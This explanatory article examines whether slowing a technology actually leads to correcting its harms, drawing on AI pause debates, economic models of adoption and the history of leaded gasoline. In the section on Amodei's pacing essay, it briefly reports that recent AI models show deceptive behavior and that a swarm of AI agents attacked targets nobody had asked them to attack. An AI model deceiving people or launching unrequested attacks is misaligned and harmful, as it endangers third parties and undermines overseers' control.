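# Whether slower technological change actually leads to correcting its harms

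## The claim that slowing down gives time to fix harms

New technologies often cause harms that their makers did not foresee or did not disclose. People who want to slow a technology down commonly argue that a slower pace gives society more time to find and fix such harms before they spread further or become too difficult to undo. Most of the current debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but the argument applies to any technology, and the evidence from older ones is mixed. American companies sold leaded gasoline for decades after scientists warned in the 1920s that it would poison people, while the German maker of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, withdrew the drug within days of a public warning.

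The argument combines the claim that slowing a technology down gives people time with the claim that they then use that time to fix harms. The first claim is close to true by definition, but the second depends on institutions, incentives and law, and a slower pace does not guarantee it.

### Forms of the claim

"Slowing down" covers several proposals. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, includes a general fall in the speed of progress, a shift of effort from riskier work to safer work, and a halt to some category of work until researchers have strong confidence in its safety. Four forms matter for the question of fixing harms:

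- A pause stops one activity, such as training larger AI models, for a set period or until some condition holds.
- A limit on the rate of progress lets development continue but restricts how fast new systems gain capabilities. In AI the current word for this is "pacing".
- Slow adoption leaves inventors alone and concerns how quickly people and organizations put inventions to use.
- Keeping people as the agents in AI-assisted work means that the AI system drafts, searches or advises while a person decides and acts. Change then runs at human speed, because an organization can move no faster than its staff can follow.

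These forms of slowing down give time to fix harms at different stages. A pause on training does not change a product already in people's homes, and slow adoption has no effect on accidents inside a developer's laboratory.

### The pause letter of 2023

The best-known request for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

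The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Systems that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, establish liability for harm and fund safety research. A less specific aim was to "give society a chance to adapt".

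The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) concedes that the governance measures would take longer than six months. The institute's staff mainly hoped that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate. They cited a precedent in biology, where scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) and then agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference of 1975. The staff also explained that the pause would not affect AI systems already on the market. Any harm from those systems would have continued unless somebody dealt with it separately.

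The companies did not pause. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" among technology firms, although he had never expected the letter to stop them. The episode is evidence that such time is hard to obtain, but it does not show whether people would have used the time well.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that the 2023 proposal made little sense but that a slowdown now makes a good deal of sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) judges a slowdown by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?" He argues that there was no good answer in 2023 because models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them for alignment risks (the risk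 that a system acts against its developers' or users' intentions) was therefore like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that the models of 2026 do show such behavior and that researchers can learn from it.

Two developments persuaded Amodei that the time is also necessary. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing much faster because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposes that companies continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators with employee-like access confirm that they have done so. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress,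 and governments would try to extend the coordination worldwide. He believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that society needs more time for public deliberation. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call within two days. In November, Amodei published a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which includes proposals for legislation.

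His judgment that 2023 was too early is open to dispute. An essay published that year on the blog Planned Obsolescence called it "an obvious golden age for alignment work", because researchers finally had models powerful enough for useful experiments. Amodei's argument is also mainly about preventing future failures. Technical research on future models may do that without helping people already being harmed by existing products.

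### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much of the slowness to come without a pause. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes four stages: inventing AI methods, building products, adoption, and diffusion, the wider process by which use spreads through society. They argue that benefits and harms arise mostly at the later stages, which have their own speed limits. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Caution slows adoption further in dangerous settings, where tools can fail despite promising tests.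 One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for building resilience rather than waiting for problems to sort themselves out. Resilience means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Examples are early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

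They also see a weakness in requiring a human to approve each decision an AI system makes, because this removes much of the benefit of automation. Either the human approves decisions without really checking them, or a competitor with a less safe arrangement wins. They prefer audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions.

How much time slow diffusion gives is uncertain. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, raises the possibility that impacts are gradual only at first. One of the pair's supporting judgments is already out of date. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they held that the AI community was nowhere close to AI that improves itself; a year later Amodei described the process as starting across the industry. This does not undermine their main argument, which rests on obstacles outside the technology, such as laws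 and working habits, that a better model does not remove. But some harms can arrive quickly even if the economy as a whole changes slowly. In the same guide, the pair concede that AI companions and "AI psychosis" (delusions that chatbots appear to encourage) took most observers by surprise.

### Doubts about slowing down

Some critics think a slowdown achieves little and does a lot of harm. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a response to the 2023 letter, argues that six months would hardly matter over decades of development and would hold up valuable innovation. The harm done by delay is easy to overlook, but even people who favor restraint acknowledge it. Grace gives many examples of societies slowing valuable technologies out of caution. One is an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines that lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a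 year worldwide.

Other doubters sympathize with the aim but object that time alone does nothing. The Planned Obsolescence essay, for example, favors slowing AI development immediately, but instead of a six-month pause it prefers requiring outside auditors to test each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities. It argues that a pause would gain little unless people used it to set binding standards and build good tests. A pause might even have backfired, because only OpenAI was then in a position to train a model larger than GPT-4. Its rivals could have used the six months to catch up, and the race would have been fiercer afterwards.

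A related view is that the order of inventions matters more than their speed. Cars were on the roads for decades before seat belts came into wide use, and slower progress in both would have left the same gap. Earlier work on seat belts would have helped. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Clinical trials fit the same pattern, because they delay a drug only for as long as it takes to answer a particular question about its safety.

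In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) accepts much of this and still defends restraint. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats the ability to hold back as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress in safety methods and the ability to measure risk. Safety work takes time, and it is useless if a dangerous step comes before it is done. But restraint has practical difficulties. Halting development is simpler than building institutions that can judge when the next step is safe and permit it. International restraint may concentrate power or hand an advantage to authoritarian states. It may also create an "overhang", a stock of unused progress that arrives all at once when the restraint ends, in a society that has not adapted to it.

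Others think the proposed slowdowns are far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very low will take many years, and recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long the safety work will take, which nobody can yet measure well.

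### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The difficulty of timing is older than the AI debate. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot tell what its social effects will be. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control"; most later writers call it the Collingridge dilemma. Entrenchment is the growth of investment, habit and dependence that makes a technology harder to change the longer it is in use.

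Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that scholars often cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage much less with his work. Collingridge wanted people to introduce easily altered technologies in small steps, so that they could find mistakes while these were still easy to correct, rather than rely on better forecasts.

Slowing down does not always ease the dilemma. If people learn about a harm only through widespread use, and the technology also becomes entrenched through use, then halving the speed of adoption delays both equally. When the harm shows, the technology is as hard to change as it would have been without the slowdown. A slowdown helps more if people can learn about the harm in other ways, such as through laboratory tests or by following a small group of early users for years. Economists have built formal models of this trade-off.

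Legal scholars describe a similar difficulty as the "pacing problem": technology changes faster than the laws and agencies that govern it. (Amodei uses "pacing" in an unrelated sense, though his proposal partly addresses this problem.) Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. It notes that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI firms. Slowing the technology narrows the gap only if lawmakers keep working during the extra years instead of waiting for the problem to become urgent again.

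### Correction and its five steps

Testing the claim on past cases requires a strict definition of "fixing" a harm. A correction is a change that ends or sharply reduces a harm for the people exposed to it. Official recognition, an apology or compensation does not count on its own, because the harm may continue after all three. The correction lag is the number of years between the first credible public warning and the correction. It excludes earlier years in which a company privately knew of the danger, even though people were already suffering.

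Five things must happen for a harm to be corrected. The division into these steps is this reference's own, made to compare cases. A loose stair in an apartment building illustrates them.

| Step | What has to happen | The loose stair |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone measures the harm | Tenants notice that several people have fallen this year |
| Attribution | People accept its cause | The landlord agrees that the stair is to blame, and not careless tenants |
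| Motive | Someone able to act has a reason to | The landlord fears a lawsuit |
| Authority | Someone has the legal power to act | The landlord owns the staircase; the tenants may not rebuild it |
| Removal | Someone carries out the change, and it lasts | A carpenter replaces the stair and it stays firm |

The steps can overlap or happen in a different order. For example, a city inspector may have the authority to order repairs long before anyone falls. But if any of these steps doesn't happen, the stair stays loose, however long the tenants wait.

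Extra time most clearly helps people detect harms and attribute them to a cause, because some injuries appear only years after exposure and studies that separate one cause from another are slow. Time alone does not make a company more willing to give up a profitable product, nor does it change an agency's legal authority, which stays the same until a legislature or a court changes it. The motive to fix a harm can even weaken over time, as more jobs and habits come to depend on the product.

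A harm can be common knowledge and still go uncorrected. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge's dilemma, distinguishes knowing enough about a risk from being able to act on it. Acting requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, none of which comes from knowledge of the risk alone. For example, a regulator may understand a danger but have no usable legal power to stop it (a mandate gap).

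People who could stop a harm most often lack the motive to do so when they don't bear its consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American meatpacking, mining and steamboats, where companies cut corners on safety because the harm fell on workers and customers, who could not easily judge the danger. Companies stopped competing to cut corners once regulation made them pay for the harm. With social media, they argue, attributing the harm is the harder step. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the injury to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still dispute which harms recommendation algorithms cause.

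A technology may stay in use even when people generally agree that it should be removed. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the enormous costs of failing to modernize it have become apparent.

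## What economic models assume about waiting and learning

Economists have turned Collingridge's dilemma into the question of how fast a regulator should let a technology spread while nobody knows whether it is harmful. In their models, the regulator can learn about the harm in two ways. Learning by waiting happens as time passes, without wider use of the technology, for example through laboratory studies. Learning by doing happens only when the technology is used at scale. The best speed depends on which kind of learning is possible and on whether people can stop using the technology once they have started.

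### Harms that time reveals

The best-known argument for going slowly comes from *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). The paper describes an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a "disaster" at an unknown date reveals the danger, and every sector still using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities. Some sectors can switch back at once, but others cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

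In the model, the date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have switched to the new technology. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous, whether or not anyone uses it. In the model's numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and if the technology is dangerous, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

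In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should switch to a new technology when its gain from switching exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. They calculate that loss by multiplying the chance that the technology is dangerous, the rate at which a disaster would then arrive, the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the damage it would suffer if stuck. As the chance of danger falls, more sectors should switch, starting with those that have the least to lose. In their example, half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With these values, adoption should take about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

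If the technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years. A more promising technology should be adopted more slowly because it also does more damage where people cannot stop using it. And when the long-run gains are very large, a short delay loses only a small share of them.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The example starts the two technologies at equal quality, so sectors give up little by waiting at first. The result also depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back the moment a disaster struck, the expected loss would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it became better.

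Without intervention, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most vulnerable sectors until a set date. They assume that people learn about harm simply as time passes, and defend this by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave that possibility to later work.

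### Harms that only use reveals

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied to the 2023 pause letter and to Acemoglu and Lensman in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He argues that laboratory tests cannot measure some harms. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once millions use it.

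His model has two periods. In each, the regulator chooses a level of adoption, x, between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage d, which is larger than b. The regulator initially believes the technology is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance that the first period exposes the harm equals the level of adoption, so the regulator learns nothing without some adoption and finds out for certain whether the technology is harmful with full adoption. The regulator multiplies second-period payoffs by a discount factor δ.

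Suppose that b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, that the chance of harm is 30%, and that the regulator can reverse adoption. Full adoption has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period, so a regulator who could not learn anything would refuse it. But the first period also shows whether the technology is harmful. With a probability of 70% it is safe, and people go on using it for a payoff of 1. Otherwise the regulator withdraws it, for a payoff of 0. The whole plan is worth

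−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.43.

Risking a loss in the first period is worthwhile because of what adoption teaches. In general, full adoption is worthwhile as long as b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is positive, which requires μ to be below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). With these numbers the limit is about 39%, compared with b/d, or 25%, without learning.

In the model, a very small trial can be worse than none. At a 30% chance of harm, a trial below about 22% of full adoption is a pure loss, because the regulator would still consider the technology too risky to continue even if nothing went wrong. This seems to conflict with Gans's newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), which recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while the damage can still be limited. Both can be right if a small trial with careful monitoring reveals more than its size suggests, but the model rules this out by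 tying the chance of discovery to the level of adoption.

When adoption is irreversible, the regulator can expand use in the second period but cannot reduce it. If the chance of harm is low enough for full adoption to follow a quiet first period, adopting at level x is worth

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The part before the middle plus sign is the value of adopting a share x now and everything later, without learning. The rest is the value of learning. If the technology is harmful, the regulator finds out with probability x and can then protect the remaining share, 1 − x. Learning therefore has no value at x = 0, because the regulator finds out nothing, or at x = 1, because nobody is left to protect.

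With a 20% chance of harm, the expression becomes 0.2(x + 0.9) + 0.54x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 69%. Partial adoption at that level is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption at once and 0.18 for no adoption in the first period. The 0.43 matches the earlier figure by coincidence. The same calculation for other chances of harm gives the following results.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
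|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

At a 30% chance of harm, reversibility makes the difference between adopting the technology everywhere and not adopting it at all.

All these figures come directly from the payoffs, because Gans's 2024 draft appears to misprint two formulas. For reversible adoption, the draft has d − δb where the payoffs give d + δb. This would raise the limit from 39% to 61%, but full adoption is already worth −0.55 at a 50% chance of harm. For irreversible adoption at a 20% chance of harm, the draft's formula gives an adoption level of 94%, which is worth 0.40, while the payoffs give 69%, which is worth 0.43. The draft also recommends some irreversible adoption up to a 33% chance of harm, but under the payoffs the regulator does better by not adopting at all once the chance exceeds about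 29%.

None of this changes the direction of the argument. In the published version, which has the same title, Gans (2025) again concludes that learning by doing generally favors faster adoption, and does so more strongly if adoption may be reversible.

A regulator can still do better by waiting if laboratory tests are good enough at detecting harm. With the same payoffs and a 30% chance of harm, delaying the technology for one period of testing beats full reversible adoption only if the tests would catch a real harm at least 75% of the time. Gans thinks such testing works best where the laboratory resembles the world outside, as it often does for drugs and building materials, and worst where the harm depends on how people respond to one another. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary, says that a pause makes sense if people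 can learn about the harms during it, and otherwise only for someone who is very worried.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle way in which the regulator first decides whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must test it in a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the evidence to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Withdrawing a system from a trial should be easier than from the whole economy.

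### Both kinds of learning at once

People learn about most technologies both through use and through the passage of time. A side effect may appear only after many people have used a product and several years have passed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in its model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator about the dangers, and its interests differ from society's because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gain.

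Koh and Sanguanmoo favor an adaptive speed limit over a tax, a permanent ceiling, or a more complicated scheme. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and revises the cap as new information arrives. She sets it at the pace she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and knew only what she knows now.

In the first theorem, the regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, so she looks for the rule that does best in the worst case. The theorem states that no other rule does better by this standard than the adaptive speed limit. The intuition is that a firm moving slower than the limit has a reason to hold back, perhaps because it has seen bad news or wants to keep its options open. Since society cares more about harm than the firm does, it would also welcome a delay over any danger serious enough to slow the firm.

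The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only "time-consistent" rule among those that do equally well in the worst case. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to replace it, whatever has happened so far. A regulator who announced one of the others would at some point want to abandon it, and a firm that expected this could plan around it.

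In the models so far, waiting only brings information. In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a harmful technology turn safe at some rate, for example because researchers find a technical remedy or legislators pass a law. They assume this rate stays the same or falls as the technology grows, because harms at a large scale are harder to mitigate. This comes closest to the popular argument for buying time, but the rate is an assumption. If a harmful technology has a 10% chance of turning safe each year, it has about a 65% chance of doing so within ten years, but if the rate is zero, it will still be harmful after ten years.

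Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not the Gans of the two-period model), examines how much depends on such an assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Gan bases the numbers on judgments by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start lowers that chance to 40%.

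If safety research produces nothing, slowing down can make matters worse. In Gan's scenario, a rule that limits capability research and stretches development from 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in operation for longer. But a year's pause at the very beginning still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the early models are not very dangerous and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the more dangerous stages faster. The pause's benefit depends on counting danger only until development is complete and on assuming that faster progress does not make each step more dangerous. Both effects are small compared with that of productive safety research.

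### The chance that someone acts

In all three models of learning, the response to bad news is automatic. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that after a disaster firms stop using the technology wherever they can, because the damage to the firms themselves outweighs the benefits. They note that without this assumption firms would keep using it even in sectors that could switch back. In Gans's reversible case, a regulator who learns of harm sets adoption to zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo give their regulator a cap that no firm can break, although they write of real AI policy that "perhaps policy action will not materialize even if warranted". Of the five steps of correction, learning supplies detection and attribution, while the models simply assume motive, authority and removal.

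Gans's example can show how much this matters. The following extension is this reference's own illustration. Let r be the probability that a harm signal leads to action. With reversible adoption and a 30% chance of harm, the plan was worth 0.43 on the assumption that r = 1. If nobody acts, people go on using a harmful technology in the second period, at a net loss of 4 − 1 = 3. Multiplying by the 30% chance of harm and the discount factor gives 0.3 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.81. The plan is therefore worth

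0.43 − 0.81(1 − r).

Adopting the technology in order to learn about it has a negative expected value when r, the chance that someone will act on the evidence, is below about 0.47. At r = 0 the plan is worth −0.38, the same as if nobody had learned anything.

Learning by waiting also requires someone to act on what is learned. Suppose the regulator keeps the technology out for one period while a laboratory finds out for certain whether it is harmful. If she acts on the result, waiting is worth 0.63, which is better than learning by doing because nobody is harmed in the first period. If companies sell the product whatever the laboratory finds (r = 0), waiting is worth −0.18, which is the expected loss of 0.2 per period, discounted because it starts one period later. If the periods went on forever, the expected loss would be 2.0 with immediate adoption and 1.8 with a one-period delay. The delay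 would spare the people who would have been exposed during that period, but it would not correct the harm that follows.

How likely a regulator is to act on evidence of harm may depend on when the evidence arrives. After a laboratory study, she has to keep a product off the market, but after a period of use, she has to take it away from people who have come to depend on it. If she can always refuse a product but never withdraw one, waiting is worth 0.63 and adopting is worth −0.38. A slowdown before release is therefore most valuable where withdrawal is unlikely, provided that the regulator can refuse the product. Her ability to refuse depends largely on the burden of proof, which determines whether she must show that a product is harmful before restricting it or the maker must show that it is safe before selling it.

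The same point strengthens Acemoglu and Lensman's case for caution. A sector that could switch back but does not is as stuck as one that cannot. In their example, half of the sectors cannot switch back. If only half of the others switch back after a disaster, three quarters of all sectors are stuck, and the expected loss from adopting early rises by 50%.

Widespread use may itself reduce r. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025), a political economist at Stanford University, describes a race between policymakers, who are learning how to regulate a technology, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. By the time policymakers know what to do, the industry may be strong enough to stop them. He gives the example of cryptocurrency firms, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections. His remedies include giving an independent agency clear authority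 before the industry becomes powerful. Without such a measure, a regulator who relies on learning by doing faces Collingridge's dilemma again.

None of the models includes an estimate of r, but the historical cases are evidence about it. The two-period model doesn't specify how long a period is. If r is the chance of action in any one year, a constant r of 50% means an average correction lag of two years after the warning, and an r of 5% means an average of twenty. Gans cites leaded gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, as harmful products that were "eventually banned". Much of the harm in such cases depends on how long the ban takes.

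## Leaded gasoline: a pause in 1925, then fifty years of delay

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid that stops engine knock, the premature ignition of fuel that limits an engine's power. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors discovered this in the early 1920s, and leaded gasoline went on sale on February 1, 1923. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year. Lead damages the brain, especially in young children, and researchers have found no clearly safe level of exposure.

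Leaded gasoline is an unusually direct test of the claim that time lets people fix a technology's harms. In 1925 the manufacturer stopped selling the lead additive so that scientists could investigate it. Sales resumed after the investigation, and Americans breathed lead from gasoline for another half century.

### Warnings and deaths, 1922–1924

The first known warning came in October 1922, before the first sale, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that the additive would be "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. According to the historians Rosner and Markowitz in *A 'Gift of God'?*, an assistant surgeon general responded by asking for experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there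 was a risk. He preferred to rely on industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the question had received serious consideration, although "no actual experimental data has been taken".

General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract, in 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By the following summer the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, had gained the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. Bureau officials even avoided the word "lead" in their internal letters.

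Of the 49 workers who processed the additive at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, five died and 35 fell severely ill in October 1924. Many had hallucinations and tremors. Reporters later found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at a DuPont plant in the same state. Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts at least 17 deaths among refinery workers in all. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline.

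The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal tests showed no danger to the public. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that critics at Harvard and elsewhere thought the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. The deaths didn't establish whether the public was in danger either, because they came from the concentrated additive, which everyone agreed was poisonous. The open question was what small amounts in exhaust would do to people over many years.

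### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl stopped distributing the additive on May 5, 1925, after drivers had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline. Fifteen days later, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming opened a conference in Washington. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he explained in his opening remarks that no federal law gave his agency jurisdiction over interstate shipments of such substances, "even should it be determined that they are injurious to public health". Only states and cities could restrict them. Cumming was not worried, because he had received assurances that compulsion would be unnecessary if the additive proved harmful.

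Much of the argument that day was about the burden of proof. Robert Kehoe, an industry toxicologist, pointed to the lack of evidence that the public had suffered. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, though few people knew it. He argued that 27 months of sales should have been long enough for poisonings to appear.

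Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had already explained why a lack of reported cases proved little. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, quotes a speech from that April in which Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. At the conference he added that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would miss a mild case if the patient had inhaled the lead. He and several others wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe before selling it. But most of the public health officials thought it unfair to ban a useful product without definite proof of harm.

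The conference hardly discussed alternatives, although Cumming had intended to spend time on them. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30% alcohol and praised its resistance to knock. Its drawback was the price of alcohol, which he put at two dollars a gallon. By April 1925 he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were telling the press that there was no known alternative to tetraethyl lead. A government report completed a few days before the conference, but not released, showed that about two dozen other countries routinely used other antiknock fuels, mostly alcohol blends.

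The meeting lasted less than seven hours. Those present endorsed the halt in sales and asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, who were to report by January 1 if possible. Their investigation was to use only public money.

### What the pause produced

The US Public Health Service reported the results in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Investigators examined 252 men over fifteen days in October and November 1925 in Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio, where some customers still had supplies of the additive. The group included 113 drivers, 77 of whom used leaded fuel, and 78 garage and filling-station workers, 57 of whom handled it. The other 61 men worked in factories with heavy lead dust and served as a check on whether the tests could detect lead.

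The study was careful for its time. Each man received a random number, so most of the examining physicians and laboratory staff did not know what fuel he used. Drivers who used leaded gasoline excreted no more lead than other drivers. Garage workers who handled it excreted somewhat more than those who did not, and more of them had stippled red blood cells, a sign of lead absorption. Both signs were strongest in the men with the most contact. But none of them had recognizable lead poisoning, and on January 17, 1926, the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided suitable regulations controlled it. Sales resumed after a halt of more than nine months.

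The committee was more than a tool of the industry. One member, David Edsall of Harvard, had criticized the animal tests and told the conference that the hazard was clear, and he signed the report with the others. But the committee's study could not have found the harm Henderson predicted. All the subjects were adult men, most of them fit enough to work, and those who used leaded fuel had done so for about two years. Leaded gasoline had never exceeded 5% of sales in either city, so nobody in the study had lived in a place where most cars burned it.

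Gans's model of adoption, in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the level of use, gives a rough idea of how little such a result should count. Suppose that someone thought in 1925 that the fuel had a 30% chance of being harmful. A trial at 5% of full use would miss a real harm 95% of the time, so a reassuring result should lower that estimate only to

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7) = 0.29.

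The committee recognized most of these weaknesses. It warned that longer experience might reveal "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character" and that conditions might change once the fuel was widely used. It urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research. According to Needleman and Gee, the final report left out one member's recommendation to keep looking for alternatives.

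A longer halt might have produced a larger study and better animal tests, but it could not have shown what decades of leaded exhaust do to children, since a halt in sales also stops most of the exposure. Somebody had to follow the public's health after sales resumed, as the committee wanted, and the Public Health Service never did. Its proposed regulations covered blood tests for workers who made or mixed the additive, warning labels, and ventilation in garages, but not monitoring of the general public.

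The burden of proof mattered more than the length of the halt. Henderson's rule would have kept leaded gasoline off the market on the same evidence, because the 252 examinations did not show that it was safe.

### Kehoe's comparisons and Patterson's measurements

Kehoe proposed that the follow-up research continue at the industry's expense. For about the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all studies of the additive. Much of the work took place at a Cincinnati laboratory that Kehoe directed. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had founded it with a gift of $130,000.

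In his early research, Kehoe compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who had other jobs in the same plant, whom he called "unexposed". Both groups excreted lead. He concluded that lead was naturally present in everyone and so could not be very harmful at those levels. Critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated. Kehoe eventually accepted this and went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the food, the utensils and the villagers' excreta, and took this as evidence of a natural level.

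He had shown that lead was common, but not that it was natural, let alone harmless. The 1926 committee had come close to the same mistake. When its chemists found lead in the stools of ten laboratory workers with no known exposure, its report referred to "what might be called normal feces".

Comparing factory workers with their neighbors can hide the harm lead does. Suppose that people's bodies would naturally contain 1 unit of lead, but the general population carries 600 and factory workers carry 700. A researcher who compares the two groups finds about 17% more lead in the workers. If both groups have similar health, lead appears safe, even though it may be making both ill.

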